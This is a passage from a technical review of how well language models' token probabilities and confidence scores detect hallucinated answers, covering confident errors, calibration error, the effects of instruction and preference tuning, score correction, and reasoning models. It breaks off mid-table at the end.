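To set the threshold, let $W(t)$ be the number of wrong answers with a certainty above $t$, and $R(t)$ the number of correct answers with a certainty below $t$. Then

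$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big( W(t) + R(t) \big)$$

The threshold is the cut-off that minimizes the total number of wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected. Suppose four wrong answers score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90, and four correct ones score 0.45, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. A cut-off of 0.42 accepts only one wrong answer, the one at 0.90, and rejects no correct ones. Raising it to 0.92 would reject that wrong answer but also two correct ones.

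Simhi and colleagues fitted the certainty threshold to equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although right answers were far more common in their data. Fitting it to the natural mix gave a lower threshold, and more wrong answers exceeded it. Their choice therefore lowers the reported share of high-certainty errors.

### How many errors exceed the threshold

Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts had probabilities above the best threshold. For Mistral-7B in the child setting on TriviaQA, that threshold was 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, consistent with a general tendency of instruction tuning to raise probabilities. Gemma-2-27B assigned its errors probabilities as high as those from Gemma-2-9B, a model one-third its size, or slightly higher.

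A stricter cut-off would catch more of these errors, but it would also reject many correct answers. In the child setting on TriviaQA, Mistral-7B gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 correct ones. If a higher cut-off rejected another 4% of the correct answers, that would be about 757 answers, more than the total number of errors.

Some wrong answers would receive high probability even with perfect calibration. Among 1,000 answers with a calibrated score of 0.95, about 50 are wrong. They have the same score as the other 950, so any threshold accepts or rejects all 1,000 together.

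The table lists the examples that Simhi and colleagues give of high-certainty errors, all from the child setting on Natural Questions.

| Model | Question (shortened) | Earlier answer | Answer counted as wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Measure of the number of species in an area | biodiversity | species richness | 0.31 |
| Llama | Who wrote the song "The Climb" | Alexander | Miley Cyrus | 0.42 |
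| Mistral | Random genetic change in a small population | genetic drift | mutation | 0.49 |
| Gemma-Instruct | Who played the mom on *Lost in Space* | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |
| Llama-Instruct | Gas given off by concentrated hydrochloric acid | hydrogen chloride | hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Who published the Harry Potter book | Scholastic Inc | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |

The base models' three examples of "high certainty" all have probabilities below 0.5. For these models, the result shows that right and wrong answers overlap in the middle of the scale, not that the models were nearly certain of their errors.

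Some of the examples also may not be errors. "Species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area, so Gemma's answer is right. Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 version of *Lost in Space* and June Lockhart in the 1965 original, so both answers are correct.

In the hydrochloric acid example, as in the earlier "John Marshall" example, the right and wrong answers share a first token, so its probability of 0.98 doesn't show which gas the model favored. However, the semantic entropy was almost 0, which means the sampled answers agreed in meaning.

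Simhi and colleagues tried to remove mislabeled answers by dropping synonyms, close spellings and other suspicious cases, which took out between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors. Such filters compare an answer with the reference, so they miss a second correct answer that looks quite different. Six examples are too few to estimate how often this happened, but the true share of confident errors could be somewhat lower than reported.

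### Do the same errors recur?

Simhi and colleagues measured how much the confident errors in the child setting overlapped with those in the Alice-Bob setting, since the overlap would be small if high certainty on a wrong answer were specific to one prompt. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. For comparison, they drew 10,000 random subsets of each setting's errors, matching the sizes of the confident sets.

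For Llama on TriviaQA, the confident errors overlapped by 27.42%, compared with 3.55% for the random subsets. The other models and datasets also showed more overlap than chance. A wrong answer that gets a high probability after one introduction is therefore more likely to get a high probability after the other.

This doesn't establish that confident errors are a separate type of error. Probabilities depend largely on the question, so errors at any level of probability should partly recur under another prompt. For Llama on TriviaQA, an equally large group of the least certain errors overlapped by 17.91%. The contrast was stronger for Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the most certain errors overlapped by 36.48% and the least certain by 14.41%.

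In both studies by this group, the full sets of errors from two prompts overlapped by only 30% to 50%. The model would therefore often change its answer if asked again with a different prompt, which would reveal many errors that a single score misses.

### More natural prompts

Simhi and colleagues built their prompts to induce errors, and the Alice-Bob text even suggests that a mediocre performance is good enough. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, October 2025), a follow-up, tested a wider range of introductions, including instructions to be truthful. The models still gave wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the questions they had consistently answered correctly.

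Truthfulness instructions didn't prevent these errors. With prompts such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based", the three base models got 4% to 5% of the known questions from TriviaQA wrong and 8% to 12% of those from Natural Questions. After one such instruction, Mistral-7B placed the Java Trench in the Pacific Ocean instead of the Indian Ocean.

Certainty was measured with a set of "realistic" prompts, including simple requests for help and instructions that followed common prompting advice. Across models, datasets and measures of certainty, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts had certainty above that measure's threshold. The table shows some of these percentages.

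| Model | TriviaQA, first token | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, first token | Natural Questions, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 39.6 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.4 | 22.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.4 | 14.9 | 30.1 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 24.8 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 24.0 |

Semantic entropy missed fewer errors than first-token probability for three of the four models, but it missed at least a tenth of the errors. Sampling more answers from the same prompt can't expose an error that the model repeats in nearly every sample. Probes did better than the certainty scores on these cases, though they also missed some.

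The new prompts only partly address the objection. The "realistic" set still contains the child and Alice-Bob texts, and two of its other prompts include a warning that the question is tricky. Four annotators rated the prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The realistic prompts averaged 2.56, compared with 3.60 for "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. Prompts that assign the model a neutral role, such as news reporter, averaged 2.33.

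The later prompts also included only one solved example, while the knowledge check had three, so some errors may come from losing two examples rather than from the introduction. Testing each question with one example and no introduction would separate these effects.

There is better evidence that the models did store the facts. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues steered the models by adjusting their hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models had never answered correctly. Steering adds no facts, so the difference suggests that the two groups differ in what the models have stored.

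### What the percentages mean for ordinary use

The 9% to 43% range covers only errors on facts that a model knows, which are a small part of all its errors. The results for the realistic prompts give a rough estimate of that share for base Mistral-7B.

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always answered correctly in the knowledge check | 64.6% | 31.1% |
| Share of these that it got wrong after a change of prompt | 4.94% | 9.16% |
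| Resulting errors on known facts, as a share of all questions | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Share of these errors above the threshold | 17.6% | 39.6% |
| Resulting high-certainty errors, as a share of all questions | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Questions never answered correctly in the knowledge check | 31.8% | 64.2% |

On both datasets, high-certainty errors on known facts make up less than 2% of all errors. This figure is approximate because the percentages come from slightly different samples and prompts. It also excludes the 4% to 5% of questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time.

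The calculation doesn't show that a score would catch the other 98%. *HACK* reports no certainty scores for errors on questions that the models never answered correctly, and some of those errors may have high probabilities too. A model that has learned a falsehood gives the same wrong answer every time, so the knowledge check counts it as lacking the fact. Simhi and colleagues excluded such cases to study errors that ignorance can't explain. They also acknowledge that things other than their prompts may trigger errors in ordinary use.

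### Learned associations

Cheang and colleagues studied errors such as giving the wrong birthplace for Obama. They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata into unfinished sentences for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 to complete. To find out whether a wrong answer depended on what the model associated with the subject, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the computation and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They labeled an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

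By this test, 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated. Existing detectors that use the model's internal signals had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69 for Llama's associated errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for its unassociated ones. They could detect a guess about an unfamiliar person, but could hardly distinguish the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago from a correct answer. After refusal training, the model refused 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

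This contrast may partly result from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Blocking the subject's name can change a distribution more when most of the probability is on one answer than when it is already spread out. The test may therefore select errors with high probabilities, which are hard to detect by definition. Even so, about one error in seven depended on the subject as strongly as a typical correct answer did.

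Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. For Llama, the answers divided as follows:

| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors make up about 1% of the errors in the lowest group and 29% in the highest. If users ask mostly about familiar subjects, a detector tested mainly on obscure ones may therefore perform worse in ordinary use than in tests. The difference in associated errors may also partly explain why first-token entropy did better on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, than on TriviaQA in Gabriel and Wang's experiment.

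*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately created such associations, using training data in which certain family names tended to go with certain personal attributes. Models trained on this data made confident errors that detectors missed.

Suppose that 90% of the people named Varga in a model's training data were born in Porto. If the model is asked about a Varga who isn't in that data, it can reasonably give "Porto" a probability of 0.9. This probability is well calibrated if the same pattern holds for new people. But the model also gives "Porto" a probability of 0.9 for the 10% of new Vargas who were born elsewhere.

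The paper also proves, for a simplified type of model, that a model can't avoid such errors without generalizing less well, because generalizing well to new cases requires relying on these correlations. A model that only memorizes its training data makes errors that are trivial to detect, but it can't generalize.

### Confabulation in two studies from late 2026

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) divide errors by whether any change of wording, instruction or decoding settings produces the right answer. If one does, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

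With about ten rewordings of each question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. A single correct answer was enough for an error to count as a semantic illusion, so the 62% doesn't show that the models knew the answers to most of the questions they got wrong. With 30 rewordings, Gemma answered the typical semantic-illusion question correctly only 17% of the time, and Llama only 13%. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time would have a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts. Simhi and colleagues set a much stricter standard by requiring consistently correct answers.

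The confabulations include both plain ignorance and learned falsehoods. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction allowing the models to say "I don't know", the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share of errors with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Most of the confabulations were therefore on questions where the model would express doubt at least once when allowed to. The remaining 4% are the best candidates for learned falsehoods, since the model stayed wrong and never expressed doubt.

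Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of these remaining confabulations, compared with 36% of the semantic illusions, though results varied widely between detectors. Kim and colleagues use "confident" to mean that the model expressed no doubt in words, not that it gave its tokens high probabilities. Their study shows that stubborn errors are hard to detect, but it does not show what token probabilities those errors had.

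*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) measured response probabilities for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Over 784 questions, the length-normalised probability of the whole response averaged about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for all other responses, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The other responses included 147 refusals, which often scored high because they use stock phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Anyone using a high score as a sign of a correct answer would have to remove refusals first.

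The five highest-scoring wrong answers all had a score of about 0.95. In one, the model named Konrad Adenauer as the West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974, when Willy Brandt held the office. In another, it named Theodore Roosevelt as the 27th US president instead of his successor, William Howard Taft. Both answers give a famous holder of the right office. A strong association may have replaced the specific fact, but Kazei didn't test for this.

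An average score of 0.95 over a whole sentence doesn't show that the model was certain of the name "Adenauer", since many predictable tokens can keep the average high even when one token is uncertain. To tell whether the name was a confident error, we need the probabilities of its own tokens.

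## How instruction tuning changes the meaning of a probability

A cut-off that works for a base model can fail for its instruction-tuned version, because tuning changes how often answers with a given probability are right. In Simhi and colleagues' examples, the tuned models' "high-certainty" errors had much higher probabilities than the base models' did. AUROC can't detect this shift if the ranking of the answers stays the same.

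### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by score, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average score. The table gives three invented scores for the same five answers, with one bin for scores below 0.5 and one for the rest.

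| Answer | Truth | Score X | Score Y | Score Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | correct | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | correct | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| ECE | | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |

For score X, the lower bin holds answers 3 and 5. Their average score is 0.35 and half of them are right, a gap of 0.15. The upper bin holds the other three answers. Their average score is 0.80 and two thirds of them are right, a gap of 0.13. Weighting the gaps by 2/5 and 3/5 gives an average gap of 0.14.

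Score Y ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but it averages 0.97 when only 60% of the answers are right. Score Z is 0.60 for every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't be used to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

ECE depends on the bins. If all five answers shared one bin, score X would have an ECE of 0.02, because scores that are too high would cancel scores that are too low. ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that gives every answer a score of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, so overconfidence can produce a much larger ECE on hard questions than on easy ones.

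### Calibrated tokens, uncalibrated answers

Suppose a model's token probabilities exactly match the frequencies in truthful text, and it writes a two-token answer with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. If the right answer has only one wording, answers like this are right 72% of the time, the product of the two probabilities. The minimum (0.80), mean (0.85) and maximum (0.90) are all too high. As the ordering of the five scores showed, these three can never be lower than the product.

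In the "Charleston" example, the maximum is even further off, because the near-certain "eston" is well calibrated but belongs to a wrong answer.

The product of an answer's token probabilities can underestimate the probability that the answer is correct, because it leaves out other correct wordings, such as "NYC" for "New York City". Calibrated token probabilities therefore don't guarantee a calibrated score for the whole answer, whichever formula combines them.

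### Multiple-choice tests before and after tuning

Most of the early evidence on tuning comes from multiple-choice tests, where the answer can be a single letter, which removes the problems of length and wording. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, and calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse, so the models were better at weighing concrete options than at recognizing that none was right.

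In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of these models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write responses that score highly on a measure of human preferences. The tuned models looked badly calibrated. The paper shows this with curves and doesn't report ECE before and after RLHF.

OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On a subset of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after reinforcement learning.

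These comparisons did not show whether the training or the chat format was responsible. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by testing tuned models with and without the special markers that set off the user's and assistant's turns. The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
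|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Training accounts for most of the increase, and the chat format adds a little. Average accuracy also rose, from 68% to 73%, but the tuned models' probabilities exceeded their accuracy by a wider margin.

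Gemma 3 4B in chat format was wrong on 42% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.42, so it must have given nearly all its chosen letters a probability close to 1. (This assumes that the ECE covers only the chosen letters. The paper describes scoring all four options, but a model this certain would then have an ECE of about 0.21.)

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports the same pattern across five model families and four multiple-choice datasets. Many of the tuned models put almost all the probability on one letter, whatever the question, but Mistral's models did not.

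Probabilities this extreme can also damage the ranking of answers. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini returned a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. A user who sees only the probabilities can't tell which of the answers at 1.0 are right.

### Open factual answers

Free-text answers again raise the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured calibration over meanings. They gave a model five solved examples and a question, sampled 50 responses at temperature 1, and grouped them by meaning, as is done for semantic entropy. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If "Paris", "It's Paris" and other replies with that meaning make up 35 of the 50, the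 confidence is 0.70, and the model is calibrated if the largest group is right on 70% of the questions with that confidence.

They ran more than 650 such tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. When base models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated. It made little difference whether they replied in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and on the factual questions they were typically overconfident. (Written reasoning also disturbed calibration, but Nakkiran and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.)

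The most informative comparison follows one model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, through two further stages of training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the tokens of example responses, using the same penalty as the original training.
2. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the DPO version, which was markedly miscalibrated. "Instruction tuning" is therefore too broad a label for the cause, since supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions. This evidence comes from only one line of models, but a difference between training stages would explain why the calibration of tuned models with different training histories varies so much.

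*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found poor calibration after preference training, across several models and training methods.

The good calibration results for base models don't apply to the minimum or mean token probability. They are for confidence over meanings, which adds up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer and takes 50 responses to estimate. A base model can be calibrated in this sense even when the minimum token probability of its written answer is far too low or too high.

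### Why the training goal matters

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to the training penalty, which favors probabilities that match frequencies for meanings as well as for single tokens. Suppose that on each of many questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, and these meanings are right 60% of the time. The model could lower its average penalty by reducing the 70% to 60%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower this penalty.

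The rest of the explanation is less certain because it assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy to learn, and that this is one of them. To make the adjustment, the model has to estimate how likely it is to give a "Paris" answer before it writes the first token. That is plausible for a trivia question, but less so for a problem that takes many steps. The argument also requires questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions that a model may have learned.

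Training for reward has a different optimum. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and that in some class of questions answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that gives A with probability $q$ earns on average

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Maximizing reward means always giving A, with a probability of 1 and an accuracy of 60%. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so the probabilities needn't go all the way to 1.

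The reward may also be biased. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work showing that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, tend to give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct.

### Calibrated models still make errors

Restoring calibration would not remove the errors. To prove that calibrated base models must make some, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier of statements. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. They test it on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and show that

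$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration: it compares the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with how often those statements occur in the training text.

When a birthday never appears in the training data and the model must give a date, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the classifier is wrong half the time. The bound is then $1 - 1/364 - \delta$. If the model is calibrated, $\delta$ is small and nearly every date it gives for such birthdays is wrong.

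A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism. Such scoring explains why tuned models guess, but it doesn't by itself explain why the guesses get high token probabilities.

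Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For a target of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2).

The same calculation can set the cut-off for a hallucination detector. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, the best cut-off for a calibrated score is 0.75. But if an overconfident model's answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, they all pass this cut-off and lose an average of 0.6 points each.

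Even a correct probability cut-off lets some errors through. A model can also make fewer errors while being less well calibrated. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that developers use later training to reduce hallucination, which also worsens calibration.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest repair is to correct the final score without changing the model. A curve fitted to a few hundred or thousand graded answers can convert each score into the observed share of answers with that score that were right. If the curve is strictly increasing, it keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. A steep enough curve would turn score Y in the table above into a nearly perfect probability. But an increasing curve couldn't make score X rank answer 4 below answers 2 and 3, and it would give all the answers tied at 1.0 the same corrected value.

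*Rational Tuning* found that this type of correction worked well on most benchmarks, with an average ECE below 0.05 on new questions. GPT-4o's average ECE never exceeded 0.048, even though many of its answers had a probability of 1.0.

Another method, temperature scaling, adjusts the softmax temperature until the probabilities fit the graded answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature can't correct.

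A new temperature can change the order of the answers, unlike a correction of the final score. The invented example below has two one-token answers, so each answer's minimum, mean and maximum token probability are the same.

| Answer | Probabilities of the other tokens | Written token, temperature 1 | Written token, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | one at 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| G | thirty at 0.01 each | 0.70 | 0.22 |

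A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. This raises the total probability of G's thirty unlikely alternatives far more than that of F's single alternative, so G drops from first place to second. AUROC can therefore rise or fall, and it is worth measuring again after fitting a temperature to improve calibration. Applying a temperature also requires the probabilities of the alternatives, and a vendor may return only some of them.

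Both repairs normally need graded answers to the kind of question the detector will be used on, because a curve or temperature fitted to trivia may not suit medical questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) partly avoids this need by adjusting the tuned model's confidence to match its base model's on unlabeled questions where the two agree on the answer. The result depends on how well the base model is calibrated, and the method requires access to that model, which vendors of commercial models rarely give. Calibration with labeled data remains the benchmark. In one of the paper's comparisons, temperature scaling with labels cut the ECE from 0.218 to 0.041.

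Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a way to improve the calibration of P(True) without labels or a base model. Tuned models assigned an answer a probability of being true that was 0.16 higher on average when it appeared as their own reply than when the user proposed it. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the ECE by an average of 0.10. This does not change the token probabilities of the original answer, because the model has already computed them.

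## Models that write out reasoning before they answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The answer usually appears in that reasoning, so the final answer tokens mostly repeat earlier text. Their probabilities can then be close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Where the doubt goes

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of the country that hosted the 1930 football World Cup. It writes, "The 1930 World Cup took place in Argentina. The capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires. Answer: Buenos Aires". Uruguay was the host, so the right answer is Montevideo. If we ask about 1978 instead, the model writes the same text with the year changed, and its answer is right because Argentina hosted that tournament.

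The table gives invented probabilities for both responses, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token.

| | 1930 (wrong) | 1978 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| "Argentina", first mention | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| "Buenos Aires", in the reasoning | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| "Buenos Aires", as the final answer | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00 |
| Each of the other 16 tokens | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Minimum over the final answer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
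| Minimum over the full text | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Mean over the full text | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Length-normalised probability of the full text | 0.93 | 0.97 |

No score computed from the final answer tokens can distinguish these two responses. Scoring the first mention of "Buenos Aires" doesn't help either, because the model's uncertainty was about the country, not its capital.

The final answer's probability is conditional on the reasoning $r$ that the model happened to write. The probability that it gives answer $a$ to question $x$ at all is a sum over every chain of reasoning it could have written:

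$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

If the model writes "Argentina" in its reasoning 40% of the time and then almost always names that country's capital, it answers "Buenos Aires" in about 40% of attempts. But the probability of the final answer tokens is conditioned on the reasoning already written, so it is $P(a \mid x, r)$, which is about 0.99.

The full text contains the missing information, but as in other long responses, averaging the token probabilities dilutes it, and the lowest probability may come from a harmless choice of words.

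### Full text against answer tokens in mathematics

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared scores over the full text with scores over the final answer tokens. The study used mathematical problems, so its results aren't direct evidence about factual questions.

The five models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-8B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The test problems were 1,319 school-level word problems from GSM8K, 300 simpler ones from SVAMP, and 400 harder ones from GSMHard. The prompt included one solved example and an instruction to put the final number after a fixed marker. A simple search rule then used the marker to find the answer.

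Ma and colleagues computed the arithmetic mean and the length-normalised probability for both the full text and the answer tokens. They didn't test the minimum or maximum. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between scores and accuracy, and did not report AUROC. The table shows the ECE for three of the models.

| Model | Dataset | Error rate | Answer tokens, mean | Full text, mean | Full text, length-normalised |
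|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 |
| | GSMHard | 0.650 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| | SVAMP | 0.173 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.170 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 0.350 | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| | GSMHard | 0.680 | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.556 |
| | SVAMP | 0.272 | 0.244 | 0.164 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| | GSMHard | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
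| | SVAMP | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.033 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that full-text scores have lower ECE than answer-token scores for every pair of model and dataset. This holds for the arithmetic mean in all 15 pairs, though some confidence intervals overlap. It holds for the length-normalised probability in every pair except Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP, where the ECE is 0.033 for the full text and 0.028 for the answer tokens.

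For both Qwen models, the answer-token ECE almost equals the error rate on every dataset, so nearly every answer must have had a probability close to 1, as in the invented example.

Some of DeepSeek's recorded errors may come from formatting rather than wrong answers. The model learned to put its final answer in a box, which conflicts with the required format, and Ma and colleagues think this conflict is the main reason for its low accuracy.

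### Mean or length-normalised probability

Over the full text, the length-normalised probability has a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean in 11 of the 15 pairs, including all five on GSMHard. Occasional low-probability steps lower the length-normalised probability more than they lower the arithmetic mean, so Ma and colleagues suggest that these steps are evidence of an error.

A simpler explanation is that the length-normalised probability can never exceed the arithmetic mean, so switching to it lowers every score. This reduces ECE whenever the scores are too high, even if the low-probability steps have nothing to do with errors. On GSMHard, the models were often wrong and their scores were far too high.

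The four exceptions fit this explanation. Two are Qwen3-8B-Thinking on GSM8K and SVAMP, where it answered at least 95% of questions correctly, so there was little overconfidence to remove. The other two are Llama-3.1-8B on the same datasets. Ma and colleagues sampled from that model at a temperature of 1.0, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 for the others. Its text therefore probably contained more unlikely tokens, which would make its length-normalised probability too low.

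### Do full-text scores separate right from wrong answers?

Ma and colleagues give some direct evidence that token probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, which a low ECE alone doesn't show. They plotted the running average of the token probabilities over the response. The curves for right and wrong answers overlapped at first, then the average rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. They conclude that many small differences add up over the text.

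Their Brier scores suggest that the answer tokens also contained useful information in this case. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A constant score of 0.824, the model's accuracy, would get $0.824 \times 0.176 = 0.145$. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K were:

| Score | Brier score |
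|---|---|
| Constant | 0.145 |
| Answer-token mean | 0.167 |
| Answer-token mean, corrected | 0.134 |
| Full-text mean | 0.131 |

The correction is isotonic regression, which fits a curve to graded answers without reversing the order of their scores. After correction, the answer tokens did nearly as well as the full text, so most of the original gap came from scores that were too high. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same dataset, the corrected answer-token mean had a Brier score of 0.059, no better than the 0.058 of a constant prediction, so the answer tokens apparently no longer indicated whether its answers were correct.

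Correction also removed most of the difference in ECE. Afterward, the full-text mean had the lower ECE in eight pairs, the answer-token mean in six, and they tied in one. Fifty graded answers were often enough for a large improvement, but a curve fitted on one dataset didn't always work on another. For Llama-3.1-8B, a curve fitted on GSM8K lowered the ECE on GSMHard by 0.21, while one fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.19.

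Ma and colleagues also reran the model over its finished response with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They measured how much the distributions at the answer tokens changed between runs. On GSMHard, this gave the lowest ECE of any uncorrected method for all five models. However, the method takes about five extra runs, and they chose the dropout rate for each model and dataset using 100 graded answers, an advantage the simpler scores didn't have.

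### Evidence from factual questions

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested factual and common-sense questions with and without written reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. In their multiple-choice experiment, which comes closest to measuring exact answer tokens, the model either chose an option immediately or first wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning. The researchers then took the probabilities of the option labels. The table gives the AUROC of those probabilities before and after adding "Think about it step by step" to the prompt.

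| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
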